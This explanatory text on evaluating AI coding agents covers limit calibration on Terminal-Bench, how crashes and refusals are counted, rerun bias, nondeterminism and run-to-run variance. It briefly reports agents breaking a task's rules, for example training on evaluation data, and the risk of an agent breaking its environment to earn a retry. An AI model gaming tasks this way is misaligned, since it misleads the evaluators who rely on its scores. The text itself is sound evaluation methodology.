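Terminal-Bench's maintainers did this kind of calibration in August 2026, having found after the release of version 3.0 that agents failed some tasks for lack of resources. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that some tasks had passed every check before release but allowed too little time for the work that the reference solution assumed. Bauer attributes the problem to the calibration of the whole benchmark and says that reviewers saw it only when they looked at agents' results across all the tasks. Running tasks in parallel and back to back also revealed failures that a single clean run had missed.

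For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, ran the calibration experiments. They gave the tasks a lot of headroom and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. This is closer to the second rule above than to the ceiling Anthropic recommended for version 2.0, because it aims to remove the limits' influence. The maintainers increased memory and processor allocations and gave the agent eight hours for every task.

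OpenBlock had also used a flat limit, but it applied to only one entrant. Giving every agent the same eight hours removes the advantage of changing the limit, and the maintainers don't have to guess how long each task should take. However, a stuck agent can waste up to eight hours, so five trials of each of the 66 tasks could take up to 2,640 hours of container time.

The maintainers report that leading models now reach the time limit rarely or never, and that version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Most remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length. The main exception is Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and its working time varied widely. Enabling a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped,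 but the maintainers had not done so.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists Sonnet 5 at 12.4% and Opus 5 at 53.9%. Time limits probably lowered Sonnet 5's score, but a difference of more than 40 points is too large for occasional timeouts to explain. The example shows that a limit can be long enough for most agents and still affect an unusually slow one, so evaluators should count each agent's timeouts separately.

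Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, while Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. These score differences don't show how much the longer time limit helped, because the maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired about 20 others. They consider a change in the agent's resources a reason to rerun every agent, since a score under the old limits can't be converted into a score under the new ones.

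## Counting crashed, missing and excluded trials

Even with well-chosen limits, some trials end without a normal verdict, so the evaluator must decide how to count them. Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks and 25 trials crash. Its score is 70.0% if the crashes count as failures and 73.7% if the evaluator leaves them out.

### Which endings count against the agent

*When Agents Fail* (2026) gives two separate conditions for a normal trial: the agent stops on its own, and the grader receives something it can grade. A trial can fail to meet either condition because of a problem with the agent, the container, the model service or the grader.

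| How the trial ends | Usual cause | When the cause is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Image or container fails to start | Infrastructure | The scaffold needs software that the image cannot install |
| Kernel kills the container for using too much memory | Agent | The limit is tight or the machine is crowded |
| Model service fails | Infrastructure | The agent sends more requests than the service allows |
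| Agent runs out of time | Agent | The model service is slow |
| Answer exceeds the output limit | Agent | The provider applies a lower limit than it advertises |
| Model or provider refuses the task | Disputed | |
| Grader crashes | Infrastructure | The agent has damaged the environment |

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a typical rule for deciding which failures count against the agent. The benchmark has 32 tasks in which agents try to speed up scientific programs, and the score is the average share of running time saved. Running out of memory, timing out and producing overlong output all count against the agent, although they still grade whatever a timed-out agent leaves behind. They replace a trial if the cloud job disappears, the image fails to build, or the model service keeps failing after several retries. Counting timeouts against the agent is reasonable here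 because each task allows eight hours, but it would be less reasonable with a five-minute limit and a busy model service.

Some of the answers Epoch AI received were cut off because providers applied a lower output limit than it had requested. In the results, these trials look as if the model had written too much. Comparing the answer's length with the requested limit shows which limit cut it off.

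The evaluator is normally responsible for a grader crash. *Take It From Here* (2026), which tests how well agents take over existing software projects, withholds an agent's pass rate until the evaluator has fixed the fault and regraded the saved submission. But an agent that controls its environment can also break the grader. *InfraBench* (2026), whose tasks involve operating servers and networks, allows a retry without penalty only if setup fails before the agent begins. After that, damage by the agent counts against it, and a trial scores zero if the environment is too broken for the tests to run. This rule prevents an agent from getting a second attempt by breaking its environment during the first.

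Evaluators disagree most about refusals. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that search code for bugs, counts a refusal as a failure. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents that try to break into test computers, excludes refusals because it is meant to measure reasoning. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring whether users get a working program. Excluding them makes sense when measuring ability, because a refusal is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done the task.

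In Accelerate Bench, Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 trials because they flagged the content as cybersecurity or biology. Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% with those trials counted as zero and 65.6% with them excluded. The leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 67.4% on all 32 tasks, which put it 8.0 points ahead when the stopped trials counted as zero. On the 29 tasks that both models finished, its lead was only about 2.4 points, calculated from the published figures.

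Claude Code would normally have passed the flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the researchers' setup sent every request to Opus 5.5, so the trials ended. The researchers estimate that the score would have been 65.2% if Sonnet 5.5 had taken over those three tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the evaluation company Vals AI reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Opus 5 both with a fallback model and with refusals counted as failures. Another independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, counts attempts completed by a fallback model the same way as any others in its coding index.

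Artificial Analysis gives a refusal rate alongside the scores in *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. Its *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1, with the label "Default Fallback", at 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. On 89 tasks, that lead is little more than one task, so the ranking could depend on how many tasks the fallback model completed.

Some crashes never appear in the error count. *Mingbird* (2026) compared scaffolds for small open models and found that one scaffold, agent-mini, had lost its connection to the model in eight of 72 trials. The software running the trials had recorded all eight as completed. An evaluator can find such cases by checking the trials recorded as completed for any that were unusually short, used no tools or produced almost no text.

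### Four ways to count a crash

If the 25 crashed trials in the opening example were on hard tasks that the agent solves 20% of the time, rerunning them would add five passes on average.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashes as failures | 350/500 | 70.0% |
| Drop crashes from the denominator | 350/475 | 73.7% |
| Rerun until every trial has a verdict | 355/500 | 71.0% |
| Report both of the first two figures | | 70.0% and 73.7% |

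If the crashes were unrelated to the agent, its score should be 71.0%. This is (1 − e)p + eq, where e is the share of trials that crash, p is the pass rate on the rest, and q is the rate at which the agent would have solved the crashed tasks. Counting crashes as failures gives (1 − e)p, which is too low by eq, or 1.0 point in the example. Dropping them gives p, which is too high by e(p − q), or 2.7 points.

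Dropping crashes is therefore accurate only if the crashed tasks are as easy for the agent as the others. Counting crashes as failures is more accurate than dropping them when q is less than half of p, which in the example means the agent would solve fewer than about 37% of the crashed tasks.

Reporting both figures shows how much the counting rule changes the score, but the score the agent would have received without crashes may not lie between them. If the crashed tasks were easy, the agent might have solved all 25 and scored 75.0%. The range that must contain the crash-free score runs from the score with every crash counted as a failure to the score with every crash counted as a pass, and its width equals the crash rate.

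This range can be wide. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, they first removed infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the trials. If an agent passed half of the remaining trials, its pass rate over all of them could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%. Removing these trials made sense because they were studying the agents' own failures, but it would be a poor way to calculate a headline score.

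Recent benchmarks use all four rules:

- *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which includes 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its final test, gives timeouts and execution failures a score of zero and keeps every task in the denominator.
- *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior-level software engineering, reruns attempts without a valid grade and drops any that still have none.
- Epoch AI normally clears all errors before it publishes a score on its benchmarking hub. In its comparison of model providers, it retried each question up to three times and then counted it as failed, because the providers' reliability was part of what it wanted to measure.
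- *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents that use tools fail, gives results for scored trials and, in its paired comparison of harnesses, counts unscored trials as unsuccessful. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned trials received a score, so the missing ones could change the overall pass rate by about half a point at most.

Scoring missing trials as zero prevents anyone from raising a score by crashing. It also suits buyers, because an agent that often fails to start is a worse product for them. However, an evaluator with unreliable machines will report low scores for good agents.

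Reporting the number of missing trials in each condition helps readers judge how much they could distort a comparison. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of medical agents, scored 240 trials (2.2%) as zero because they timed out or produced no valid answer. The four conditions lost 63, 55, 58 and 64 trials. If the conditions were equally large and the lost trials would have passed equally often in each, the uneven losses could shift a comparison by only about 0.3 percentage points.

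### When one agent crashes more than another

Crashes distort a comparison more when they fall mainly on one agent. Suppose two agents would each solve 60 of 80 light tasks and 4 of 20 heavy ones, for a score of 64%. One agent installs large packages, and its container crashes on all 20 heavy tasks. Dropping the crashed trials raises its score to 75% (60/80), 11 points above the other agent's, although the two are equally capable. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 60%, four points below the other agent's. In Anthropic's memory experiment on Terminal-Bench, most of the trials that crashed under the tightest limit would have failed anyway, which suggests that crashes do fall on tasks that agents usually fail.

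In TerminalWorld, Chu and colleagues report two rates for every agent. The pass rate is the share of all 200 tasks that the agent passed. The resolved rate excludes tasks on which the harness failed before the agent could start, but still counts timeouts as failures. For eight models with the Terminus-2 scaffold, harness errors affected 2.5% to 5.5% of tasks. The resolved rate was 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points above the pass rate, and the models ranked in the same order on both.

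With scaffolds that the harness had to install inside the container, error rates ranged from 4.5% to 21.5%, and the order changed:

| Scaffold and model | Harness errors | Pass rate | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 58.0% | 60.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 55.0% | 57.0% |
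| Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 | 11 | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 27 | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 45.0% | 57.3% |

Leaving out the errors moves OpenHands from last place to fifth and narrows its gap behind Terminus-2, with the same model, from 17.5 points to 7.5. Neither gap reflects only the scaffolds' quality, because many of the missing OpenHands trials were on old versions of Linux, where tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. If OpenHands had solved all 43 missing tasks, it would have scored 66.5%, slightly above the best score that Terminus-2 could have reached. The pass rate with errors counted as failures is still useful in practice because it measures how often OpenHands completes tasks on this mixture of machines, including those where it won't install.

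Comparing agents only on tasks that all of them could attempt removes the imbalance. Chu and colleagues did this when they compared the eight models by type of task, using only the 179 tasks on which no model had an error. No model had more than 11 errors, but the errors together ruled out 21 tasks. The common set shrinks with each extra agent and may end up with few of the heavy tasks.

### Reruns that raise the score

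Rerunning a crashed trial is fair if the crash was unrelated to the agent's work, but rerunning one because the agent failed gives it an extra chance. If an agent solves a task half the time and a second attempt replaces each failure, its expected score rises from 50% to 75%. Keeping the first failure and averaging the two attempts still raises the score to 62.5%, because only unsuccessful first attempts get a second one.

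Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lets users combine several jobs in one submission, for instance to "rerun failed tasks". "Failed tasks" could include wrong answers as well as infrastructure errors, so evaluators should rerun only trials with infrastructure errors.

Replacing timeouts has a similar effect to replacing failures. Suppose an agent finishes in time on 60% of its trials and passes three quarters of those, so it passes 45% of all trials. If the evaluator repeats every timed-out trial until one finishes, the expected score is 75%. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, repeats trials after a timeout until one finishes without interruption. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written guidance helps agents, uses a timed-out trial only when it has no properly finished one to replace it. Both rules favour slow or erratic agents. The same bias arises if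 the evaluator repeats trials that were killed because the agent used too much memory, since the agent may eventually choose an approach that uses less.

Reading the logs of only the failed trials introduces a less obvious bias. The evaluator will find network faults in some of these trials and rerun them, but will not rerun trials that passed despite similar faults. An automatic rule that checks every trial for the same error codes avoids this bias.

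Liu and colleagues decide in advance which trial will replace a crashed one, and they keep the replacement's result whatever it is. CheckerBench allows at most two more attempts after an infrastructure error. If the agent has already finished its code, CheckerBench repeats only the grading.

Resuming an interrupted trial saves work but can give the agent extra time. In an earlier version of Accelerate Bench, each resumed trial kept its history and received a new eight-hour limit. Of 91 resumed trials, ten used more than eight hours in total. Carrying over only the remaining time would have prevented this.

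### Leaving out whole tasks

In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on the same 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This kept the comparison between the two models fair but made it harder to compare them with models that had attempted all 500. A score of 70% on 477 tasks means 334 solved. On all 500, that model's score could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. Epoch AI's 484-task subset leaves a narrower range because it omits only 16 tasks.

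Liu and colleagues removed three candidate tasks whose graders gave every program a score of zero, so the exclusion didn't depend on any agent's result. But if only one agent crashes on a task, removing the task for that agent alone means its score covers a different set of tasks from the other agents' scores. The evaluator should remove the task for every agent or for none.

### A reporting template

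Readers can apply their own rule if the evaluator publishes the counts. The table continues the example of 500 tasks, with invented causes for the 25 crashes:

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Trials planned | 500 |
| Trials with a verdict on the first attempt | 475 (350 passed, 125 failed) |
| Timeouts among these 475 | 30 (4 passed, 26 failed) |
| Crashes because the container failed to start | 9 |
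| Crashes because the model service failed | 12 |
| Crashes of the grader | 4 |
| Trials rerun from the beginning | 21 |
| Trials regraded from saved work | 4 |
| Verdicts recovered | 23 (5 passed, 18 failed) |
| Trials still without a verdict | 2 |
| Tasks excluded for every agent | 0 |
| Score with missing trials as failures | 355/500 = 71.0% |
| Score with missing trials dropped | 355/498 = 71.3% |

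The first of the two scores is the better headline figure, because its denominator is the same for every agent. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator should also decide how refusals count, which errors trigger a rerun and how many reruns are allowed, and then state these rules with the results. Others can check the totals if the evaluator publishes a list of excluded tasks and the outcome of every attempt, including those replaced by reruns.

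Liu and colleagues published this kind of account for eight agents on the earlier version of their benchmark. It lists 1,195 trials, of which 768 counted towards the results. A reader who saw only those 768 would not know that more than a third of the trials had been left out. Failures of the model service ended 215 trials, and infrastructure problems cancelled another 108. A further 65 were valid but surplus, because the researchers kept only the three most recent for each agent and task, whatever their scores.

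## Measuring how much an agent varies between identical runs

Even when a trial finishes normally, repeating it can give a different result, because the agent may write a different patch. To measure how much this changes a score, an evaluator has to run the same agent several times under identical conditions.

### Ten runs of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in February 2026 with three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for agentic coding, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers suggest. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

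| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Mean score and standard deviation | The same at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
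| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 scored 31.6% in one run and 37.0% in another. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5 points, or seven to eight of the 500 tasks. The standard deviation is more useful for planning because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs. With ten runs, the gap is typically about three standard deviations.

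The researchers write in their abstract that standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but their table shows this for only three of the six configurations at that temperature. The other three had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was higher than at the suggested temperature in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. With ten runs, an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the increases could be chance. But none of the pairs showed the decrease that many evaluators would expect.

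Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable, and it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 points with R2E-Gym.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Even at temperature 0, a model's token probabilities can change slightly between identical requests, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

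Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and add the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. A user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers because other users' traffic has changed.

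Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. The replacement routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them.

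A rounding error matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where a model's next word was either "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one hardware setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the model produced a different word. They found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

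Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They also varied the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit FP32. On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The same model's accuracy on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a standard deviation across setups of 1.67 points in BF16 and 0.37 in FP32. On a mathematics competition the standard deviation reached 9.15 points in BF16, but that test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

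The two groups disagree about part of the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a GPU schedules parallel threads, which can finish in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary model serving. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. It also notes that a model generating text normally uses no operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, because they changed the batch size and the hardware.

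Evaluators who host an open model can remove much of this variation. FP32 gives almost identical outputs but roughly doubles memory use and running time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source model server, based on the work of Thinking Machines Lab. However, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that fixing the order of additions on one type of GPU does not guarantee the same result on another. Users of a company's hosted model usually can't control the batch size, the number format or the GPU.

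Even a deterministic model would not make an agent's runs identical, because part of the text the model reads is output from the container. A test runner may print that it finished in 0.31 seconds on one run and 0.32 on the next, and from then on the model is responding to a different prompt.

Determinism also wouldn't make the score more accurate. Suppose an agent would average 60% over many ordinary runs, but scores 58.4% in a deterministic setup. Every repetition would give 58.4%, and the evaluator could mistake that agreement for precision. A deterministic mode is useful for debugging a scaffold, since the evaluator can replay the failure. For measuring a score, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above 0 if the evaluator has the resources.

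### From one differing token to opposite verdicts

Small differences matter more for agents than for models that give a single answer, because an agent's early words determine which commands it runs and therefore what it reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trials on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Even at temperature 0, the two trials usually diverged within the first 1% of the trial.

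One of their examples is django__django-9296, a task to add an `__iter__` method to Django's `Paginator` class. The class divides a long list into pages, and the method would let a program loop over those pages directly. Two trials of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

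Their first commands were then different too:

| | Trial that failed | Trial that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Token 94 onwards | "Let me search…" | "Let me check…" |
| First command | Searches one file, `django/core/paginator.py` | Searches the whole directory `django/core/` |
| What followed | Put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's Python syntax | Examined the code more widely and found the right place |
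| Verdict | Unsolved | Solved |

In the failing trial, the agent had guessed the right file, so its narrower search did not itself cause the error. The researchers attribute the opposite verdicts to the early difference in wording. But the two trials also differed in thousands of ways after that, and either could have gone wrong later for another reason. Restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the pass rates would show how much the wording mattered.

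Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because small differences have more time to grow, but their data do not test this directly. Both of their scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many current agents summarise older parts of it. Summarising could add variation, because a summary might keep an important detail in one run and omit it in another.

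### The tasks that create the variation

Two trials of a task can take completely different steps and still both pass or both fail, so an agent's score varies only because of tasks it solves in some trials and fails in others.

If an agent solves a task with probability p, the task adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks solved. This is 0.25 for a task that it solves half of the time, about 0.05 for one that it solves 95% of the time, and zero at either extreme. The figures for pass@5 and pass^5 that Bjarnason and colleagues report show how many tasks lie in between:

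| Agent | Passes all five attempts | Mixed results | Fails all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1.0 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

These shares are enough to predict roughly how much the total should vary. For any p, p(1 − p) is between 20% and 27% of the chance that five attempts give mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview, 37.4% of 500 tasks is 187, so the variance should be between about 37 and 50. That gives a standard deviation of 6.1 to 7.1 tasks, or 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with a measured 1.5 points. For Devstral-2, the predicted range is 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1 points.

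The calculation assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another. Its prediction is close to the measured values, so these runs probably had no large shared disturbance, such as an outage that made many tasks fail together. A standard deviation far above the prediction, as in FeatBench's reference runs, would be a reason to look for one.

The prediction can also show when the scores from a few runs are closer together than expected. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4-based agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in six attempts, so the verdicts on many tasks must have changed between runs. The average of p(1 − p) equals pass@2 minus pass@1, or 23.89% − 17.94% = 5.95%. On 300 tasks, this implies a standard deviation of about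 1.4 points, nearly three times the observed value. The six scores were probably close together by luck, and an evaluator who relied on them alone would have underestimated the variation. Evaluators can avoid this problem by saving the verdict for every task in every run.

### Separating agent variation from grading noise

The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured include any grading noise, because they graded new work in every run. To separate it from agent variation, an evaluator can use both repeated runs and repeated grading:

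1. Run the agent several times with the same settings and save the finished work from every trial.
2. Grade each run's saved work several times in fresh containers, without calling the model. Compute the score of the whole run each time.
3. Take the variance of each run's repeated scores and average these variances over the runs. This is the grading variance.
4. Take the variance of the runs' average scores. Subtract the grading variance divided by the number of gradings. The remainder is the agent variance.

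Step 4 includes the division because averaging several gradings removes only some of the grading noise. The table shows an invented example with four runs on 500 tasks, each graded three times.

| Run | Three gradings of the same work | Mean | Variance of the gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0%, 60.4%, 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 62.2%, 62.2%, 61.6% | 62.0% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 58.8%, 59.0%, 59.2% | 59.0% | 0.04 |
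| 4 | 61.0%, 60.8%, 60.6% | 60.8% | 0.04 |

The grading variance is 0.06, the average of the last column. The variance of the four means is 1.56, so the agent variance is 1.56 − 0.06/3 = 1.54. A single run graded once would have a variance of 1.54 + 0.06 = 1.60, and grading noise would account for about 4% of it. The evaluator has to compare variances because standard deviations don't add up. Here the standard deviations are 0.24 points for grading, 1.24 for the agent and 1.26 for both together.

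If grading noise accounts for a large share of the variation between runs, repairing the tests or voting over repeated gradings will make the score more stable. If the share is small, only running the agent more times will help. The procedure counts everything that happens before grading as agent variation, including a slow model service or a flaky test that misled the agent while it worked.

Whole-run scores are important in steps 2 and 3. If the evaluator measured the noise task by task and added it up, they would mistake a network fault that affected many tasks in one grading for many small independent errors, and their estimate of the total noise would be too low. For the same reason, the gradings should be spread over as long a period as the runs.

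### Accelerate Bench and the share due to grading

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 on Accelerate Bench, which scores agents by how much they speed up scientific programs. They graded each of the 96 finished programs from three runs of GPT-6 Astra twice more, and did the same for 77 programs by Tencent's Hy4-Preview.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation when regrading the same programs | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
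| Standard deviation between three runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Programs judged correct once and incorrect once | 3 of 96 | 7 of 77 |

For GPT-6 Astra, regrading explained about a third of the variance between runs (1.45²/2.48² = 0.34). With only three runs, the 95% interval for this ratio is 0.07 to 3.30, so the data fit almost any share. The long-run share can't exceed 1, because that would mean regrading the same programs varied more than grading new ones. The same calculation for Hy4-Preview gives about an eighth.

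These shares should not be applied to pass/fail benchmarks, because Accelerate Bench measures time. The speed-up of a typical correct program varied by about 3% between gradings, and every such change moves the score a little. Small changes in speed affect a pass/fail result only if they cross a time limit. Accelerate Bench's grader also draws new inputs for each grading on many tasks. Of the ten programs whose verdict changed, seven produced numbers within the permitted error in one grading and outside it in the other, and three failed to run in one of the two gradings.

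Grading noise probably accounts for a far smaller share of the variance on SWE-bench Verified. The two tasks that changed verdict in the Centre for Software Excellence's reference runs would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points, or about 0.3% of the variance if the total standard deviation is 1.5 points. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an agent's patch can get mixed verdicts on tasks where the reference solution does not. But Ding and colleagues also found that mixed verdicts were very rare when they regraded agents' saved patches.

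### Fifty-two runs of the same task

Ten runs of a benchmark give only ten attempts at each task. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in more depth, the flight-delay program whose score had barely changed when they re-ran finished work. They ran three scaffolds with two open models each, 52 times per combination, for a total of 312 runs. The starting program had an AUC of 0.7148.

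The six combinations averaged between 0.7361 and 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the standard deviation within a typical combination, 0.0107, so the choice of combination affected scores less than chance variation between runs did. When two scaffolds with the same model were compared on the average of three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

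GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. With about 150 runs of each model, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. But a team that ran each model only once would find the smaller one ahead 28% of the time.

The standard deviation of 0.0107 excludes ten runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The seven highest scores came from these runs, and including all ten raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. So part of an agent's variation can come from occasional rule-breaking, which an evaluator should check for before attributing an unusually high score to luck.

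These figures come from a single task, so they don't reflect the averaging that happens across a benchmark. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks that each varied this much, the standard deviation of the average score would be a tenth as large. The study therefore shows how unreliable a single attempt at one task can be, but not that the overall score on a large benchmark is equally unreliable.

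### Whether stronger models vary less

The models in the 60,000-trial study are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their standard deviations may not apply to newer models. A stronger model must vary less on a benchmark it has almost solved, because few tasks remain that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 study, HarnessTax, whose best agent succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of SWE-bench Lite. With that pass rate on 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score could be at most 0.66 points, compared with 2.2 points at a pass rate of 50%.

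On harder tasks, recent results show no such decline. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times each on the earlier version of Accelerate Bench. Hy4-Preview had the highest average score (35.8%) and the largest standard deviation (3.9 points), while Hy3 had the lowest average (11.8%) and the smallest standard deviation (0.6 points). The other six agents followed no clear order, and three runs each are too few to establish that stronger agents vary more. In the flight-delay study, GLM-5.3 scored higher than GLM-5.3 Flash, but the published intervals imply that the two varied about equally between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.010 to 0.012.

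Run-to-run variation therefore depends more on how difficult the tasks are for a particular agent than on how recent its model is. A very weak agent's score varies little because it fails nearly every task. Qwen3-32B with nano-agent had the lowest standard deviation in the 60,000-trial study, 0.7 points, and scored only 16.4%. As an agent improves, it solves more tasks on some runs but not others, and later solves them reliably. When a harder benchmark replaces a nearly solved one, the leading models again face many tasks that they solve only some of the time. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved only about half of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so many tasks could still have mixed results across runs.

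Evaluators should therefore measure the variation for their own agent and benchmark, but they need not repeat every experiment. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain changes to an agent's tools and instructions made it cheaper without lowering its score. They ran the unmodified agents three times on samples from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and used the resulting standard deviations for modified agents that they ran only once. To check this shortcut, they repeated nine of the modified experiments. Eight showed no detectable increase in variation, and for the ninth they used the larger standard deviation.

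## Estimating the uncertainty of one score

An evaluator who reports a score of 70% should also report how far it could be from the agent's true pass rate. Evaluators usually do this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true pass rate in 95% of evaluations. Its width depends partly on the run-to-run standard deviation and partly on what the evaluator means by the "true pass rate".

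### The same tasks or new tasks

The true pass rate could mean the agent's average over endless runs of these 500 tasks, or its average over all tasks of the same kind, including ones nobody has written yet. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy is a *same-task interval*, and one for generalized accuracy is a *new-task interval*. The new-task interval is wider because it also allows for luck in the choice of tasks.

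A team needs a same-task interval to judge whether its score would hold up if somebody repeated the evaluation, but a company that wants to know how well an agent fixes bugs in general needs a new-task interval. Even a new-task interval covers only tasks chosen in the same way as the benchmark's. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from a few popular Python projects, so no interval calculated from it can show how the agent would do on a bank's Java code.

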